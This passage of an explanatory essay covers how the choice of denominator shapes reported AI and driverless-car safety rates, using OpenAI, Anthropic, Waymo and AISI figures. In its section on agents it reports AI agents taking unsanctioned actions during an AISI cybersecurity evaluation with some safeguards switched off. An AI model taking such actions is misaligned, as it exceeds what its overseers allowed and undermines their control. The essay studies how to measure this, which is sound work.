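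A denominator restricted to occupied cars is an at-risk denominator, meaning that it includes only the use in which the harm could arise. OpenAI's 65% fall in failures also uses an at-risk denominator, because it covers only challenging mental health conversations. Millions of extra coding conversations wouldn't change this figure as long as the filter excluded them.

But the figure depends on what counts as a challenging conversation. Suppose that a narrow filter selects 10,000 severe conversations, and a wider one adds 40,000 milder ones in which both the old and the new model fail 1% of the time:

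| Filter | Conversations | Old model's failures | New model's failures | Fall in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 700 (7%) | 65% |
| Wide | 50,000 | 2,400 (4.8%) | 1,100 (2.2%) | 54% |

For the same two models, the wide filter gives much lower rates and a smaller improvement. If the milder conversations had contained no failures, both filters would have shown a 65% fall, although the wide one would still have given lower rates. A developer who used the narrow filter for the old model and the wide one for the new model would get a fall of 89%, from 20% to 2.2%. Widening the filter alone would have lowered the old model's rate by 76%.

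OpenAI reported a 65% fall in failures without giving the rates, so a reader can't tell whether they fell from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. Its other results used different conversations, graders and earlier models for comparison. Failures fell 89% on its automated test, and clinicians who reviewed 677 responses in challenging mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses than with GPT-4o. None of these figures is a general measure of how much safer ChatGPT became.

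False positives can dilute the at-risk rate again. Suppose that 100 messages in a million show signs of a crisis, and a filter catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 1,090 messages, about 1,000 of them ordinary. If the model fails in 20% of the 90 real cases and in none of the others, the at-risk rate is 1.7%. Adding a second million messages with no crises and the same share of false flags lowers the rate to 0.9%. A stricter second check would remove most false flags but would also miss some people whose distress is hard to recognise. The model may be most likely to fail those people, and the rate would then understate how often it fails people in crisis.

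At-risk denominators matter for advice too. The Claude study's 0.076% rate of severe potential to distort beliefs is a share of all conversations, including those about code, so it isn't directly comparable with how often a friend or a therapist would lead someone astray. If people sought personal advice in 10% of conversations, and all the severe cases were among them, the rate among those conversations would be 0.76%. If the share were 5%, the rate would be 1.5%. The overall rate is of very little use to someone seeking advice without the number of conversations in which people sought it.

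Restricting the denominator can also reduce the effect of grading errors. If a grader wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless conversations, those errors alone would produce a rate of about 0.1% across all conversations, higher than the study's reported 0.076%. In 100,000 conversations, the grader would wrongly flag about 100, compared with 76 real cases. In the 10,000 conversations about advice, it would wrongly flag only about 10.

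The right denominator is often the group that is hardest to count. In one type of fraud, for example, criminals use AI to clone the voice of someone the victim knows. An analyst can easily find the size of the population, but needs the number of people targeted to calculate how often the fraud succeeds. Mengesha and colleagues call the broader denominator "rather weak" and think even a crude estimate of the number targeted would be useful.

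### Runs, actions and hours of agent work

The choice of unit is less settled for AI agents, because one run can last for minutes or days. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported unsanctioned actions by agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the number of runs and actions for the two models involved, which allows several rates:

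| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 17 | 39.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 2 | 5.7 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 | 15.6 |

"8.2% of runs" and "15.6 actions per 100 runs" describe the same events. The share of runs better measures how often an agent oversteps at all. The rate of actions could show how much an agent does once it has started, but AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. The rate would change if an investigator divided that activity into larger or smaller pieces.

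The overall figures also depend on which models AISI tested. If it had run the five other models twice as often with the same result, the share of runs would have been 6.0% instead of 8.2%. Neither rate applies to public use, because AISI switched off some safeguards and can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Longer tasks raise the rate per run, just as longer conversations raise the rate per conversation. If every action has an independent 0.01% chance of being harmful, lengthening a run from 100 to 1,000 actions raises the rate per run from about 1% to 9.5%, while the rate per action stays the same.

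The rate per action can fall while the rate per run rises if the danger is concentrated at a few points, as it is in flying. Suppose that an agent mostly oversteps when it requests access to files at the start of a task. One short run in 100 includes a harmful action, compared with two long runs in 100, and no run includes more than one. If short runs have 100 actions and long ones have 1,000, moving from short to long tasks doubles the rate per run but cuts the rate per action from 10 to 2 per 100,000. Someone who hands over a whole task faces the doubled risk, even though the rate per action has fallen.

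An agent can also take many actions while achieving nothing. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tests self-driving software that checks its surroundings ten times a second, so a car waiting at a red light for ten seconds produces 100 records, while two seconds of driving produce 20. The paper measures how often the software's actions match its stated reasoning, and the waiting would have dominated the average. It therefore divides the route into one-metre pieces and gives each piece equal weight. Similarly, an agent that checks every second whether a program has finished could add thousands of harmless actions to its log. A developer could instead count only actions that change something, such as editing a file or sending a message.

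A rate per hour rises when an agent works faster, even if each action is as safe as before. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour, each with a 0.01% chance of harm, it takes 2 harmful actions per 100 hours on average. If faster hardware doubles its speed, it takes 4, although it also does twice as much work. Rates per hour are useful for deciding how often a person should check on an agent. For comparing two agents, a better denominator would be the number of hours a skilled person would need for the same tasks, because it doesn't change with the hardware.

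An agent that gives up easily can look safe when harm is measured per run. Suppose one agent completes 90 of 100 tasks and causes harm in three runs, while another completes 30 of the same 100 tasks and causes harm in two. The second agent has a lower rate of harm per run (2% compared with 3%) but twice the rate per completed task (6.7% compared with 3.3%). A customer who needs a certain amount of work done should use the rate per completed task.

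### How a denominator changes

A developer can deliberately improve a rate by widening a filter, including a low-risk product or changing the unit of analysis. It can also compute several rates and publish the one that fell. If the model's behaviour hasn't changed and each of four rates has an independent 50% chance of falling by luck, the chance that at least one falls is 94%. Real rates tend to move together, so the chance would be lower, but the developer would still have more than one opportunity to report a lower rate.

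Most of these changes can also happen by accident, such as when engineers update a classifier, a new feature adds an unplanned kind of message, or a company merges two products and their logs. In 2025, the US changed its rules for reporting driverless car crashes. Until then, scraping the car's underside while turning into a car park could count as a crash, but the new damage threshold excludes some minor incidents. That change affects the numerator, but it can produce the same false trend as a change in the denominator.

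Published figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo do not show that any of them deliberately changed a denominator to make a rate look better. An outsider who sees only the final percentage can't distinguish manipulation from an ordinary update. Lin and colleagues point out that operators often define the events, choose the comparison and control the exposure data. This gives operators an opportunity to mislead, but it isn't evidence that they have.

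### Rules against moving the denominator

The simplest safeguard is to publish the definition before collecting the data. The fixed form that Mengesha and colleagues use for monitoring questions would work if the developer also names the classifier version. Lin and colleagues propose a broader "evaluation contract", which would also record where the system operates, how its operator collects the data and who can examine them. Their proposal is conceptual, and they say its usefulness outside driving needs further study.

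A fixed definition goes out of date. If a chatbot gains a voice mode, for example, a definition written for text would miss the new conversations. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a question may be too narrow when many more incidents match it partly than fully. The developer should then be free to change the definition, provided it announces the change before seeing the effect on the rate.

After changing a definition, the developer can restate past figures by applying the new definition to old conversations. This requires paying for grading and keeping sensitive conversations for longer. A cheaper method is to use both definitions for one month. If the old one gives 20 per 100,000 and the new one gives 30, last year's rate of 24 becomes about 36. The conversion assumes that the ratio between the two rates was the same last year, which may be wrong if the traffic mix has shifted. Lin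 and colleagues add that some information can't be recovered if nobody recorded it at the time, so developers should decide what to log before they release a system.

Publishing the rate and volume for each stratum lets readers check for dilution. Waymo does this for driving. Its downloadable files list its miles by location, the crashes in each category and the comparisons by city and crash type, so other researchers can repeat its calculations. This would take more work for a chatbot developer, which has to grade conversations to find most harms. Measuring ten strata as precisely as it now measures the total would take roughly ten times as many graded conversations if the strata had similar harm rates.

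A developer that reports a message rate should also report the user rate and the number of affected users. This takes little extra work if the developer already links messages to accounts, and readers no longer have to convert one figure into another by guessing how much people use the system.

Barnett objects to a similar practice in aviation, where officials publish several statistics and leave readers to form an overall impression. He sees no logical basis for combining measures that rest on contradictory assumptions. His objection applies when the measures are competing estimates of the same quantity, such as the risk of boarding a flight. A message rate and a user rate measure different quantities, so a developer can reasonably publish both if it says in advance which one its safety claim depends on.

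### Secrecy, privacy and small strata

Outsiders can't calculate a safety rate if a company withholds its traffic figures, which it may consider commercially sensitive. In driving, for example, Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and other companies do not. IIHS found 70 police-reportable crashes involving the other companies, 50 of which involved Cruise vehicles, but couldn't calculate how often those companies' cars crash.

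Some analysis is possible without mileage, such as comparing the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars. In the main analysis, the share was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human one, depending on how Jang selected the crashes. But driverless cars could still have a high rate of these crashes per mile if they crashed very often in other ways, so this kind of comparison can't show which cars are safer.

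A developer can allow useful checks without revealing its total traffic. Kitagawa's formula needs only the harm rate and traffic share of each stratum, so an outsider could separate a change in behaviour from a change in mix without knowing how many conversations took place. The developer could also delay publication by six months, or give exact figures to an auditor. Developers of consumer chatbots have a weaker excuse for secrecy, because OpenAI already announces its weekly users, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish the shares of different topics.

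Privacy is a stronger objection when a stratum contains few people. A table showing that three users in a small town had conversations about suicide could help someone identify them. Leaving out small numbers only partly solves this, because readers can sometimes recover them by subtraction. AISI's announcement, for instance, doesn't state how many runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, but it gives a total of 10 and one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine. A developer would also have to leave out at least one other number or merge small strata, and merging could hide a problem that affects only one of them.

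Small strata also produce unreliable rates. IIHS reported that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag puts Waymo's distance there at about 555,000 miles. At the average human rate across the four cities, drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one more crash would have changed the percentage greatly. Waymo leaves cities out of its charts until it has driven enough miles there for a statistical comparison. That avoids misleading percentages but could delay a warning about a new city. For a stratum as small as Austin was, an operator can publish only the crash count and mileage, then add a rate once there is enough data to estimate one.
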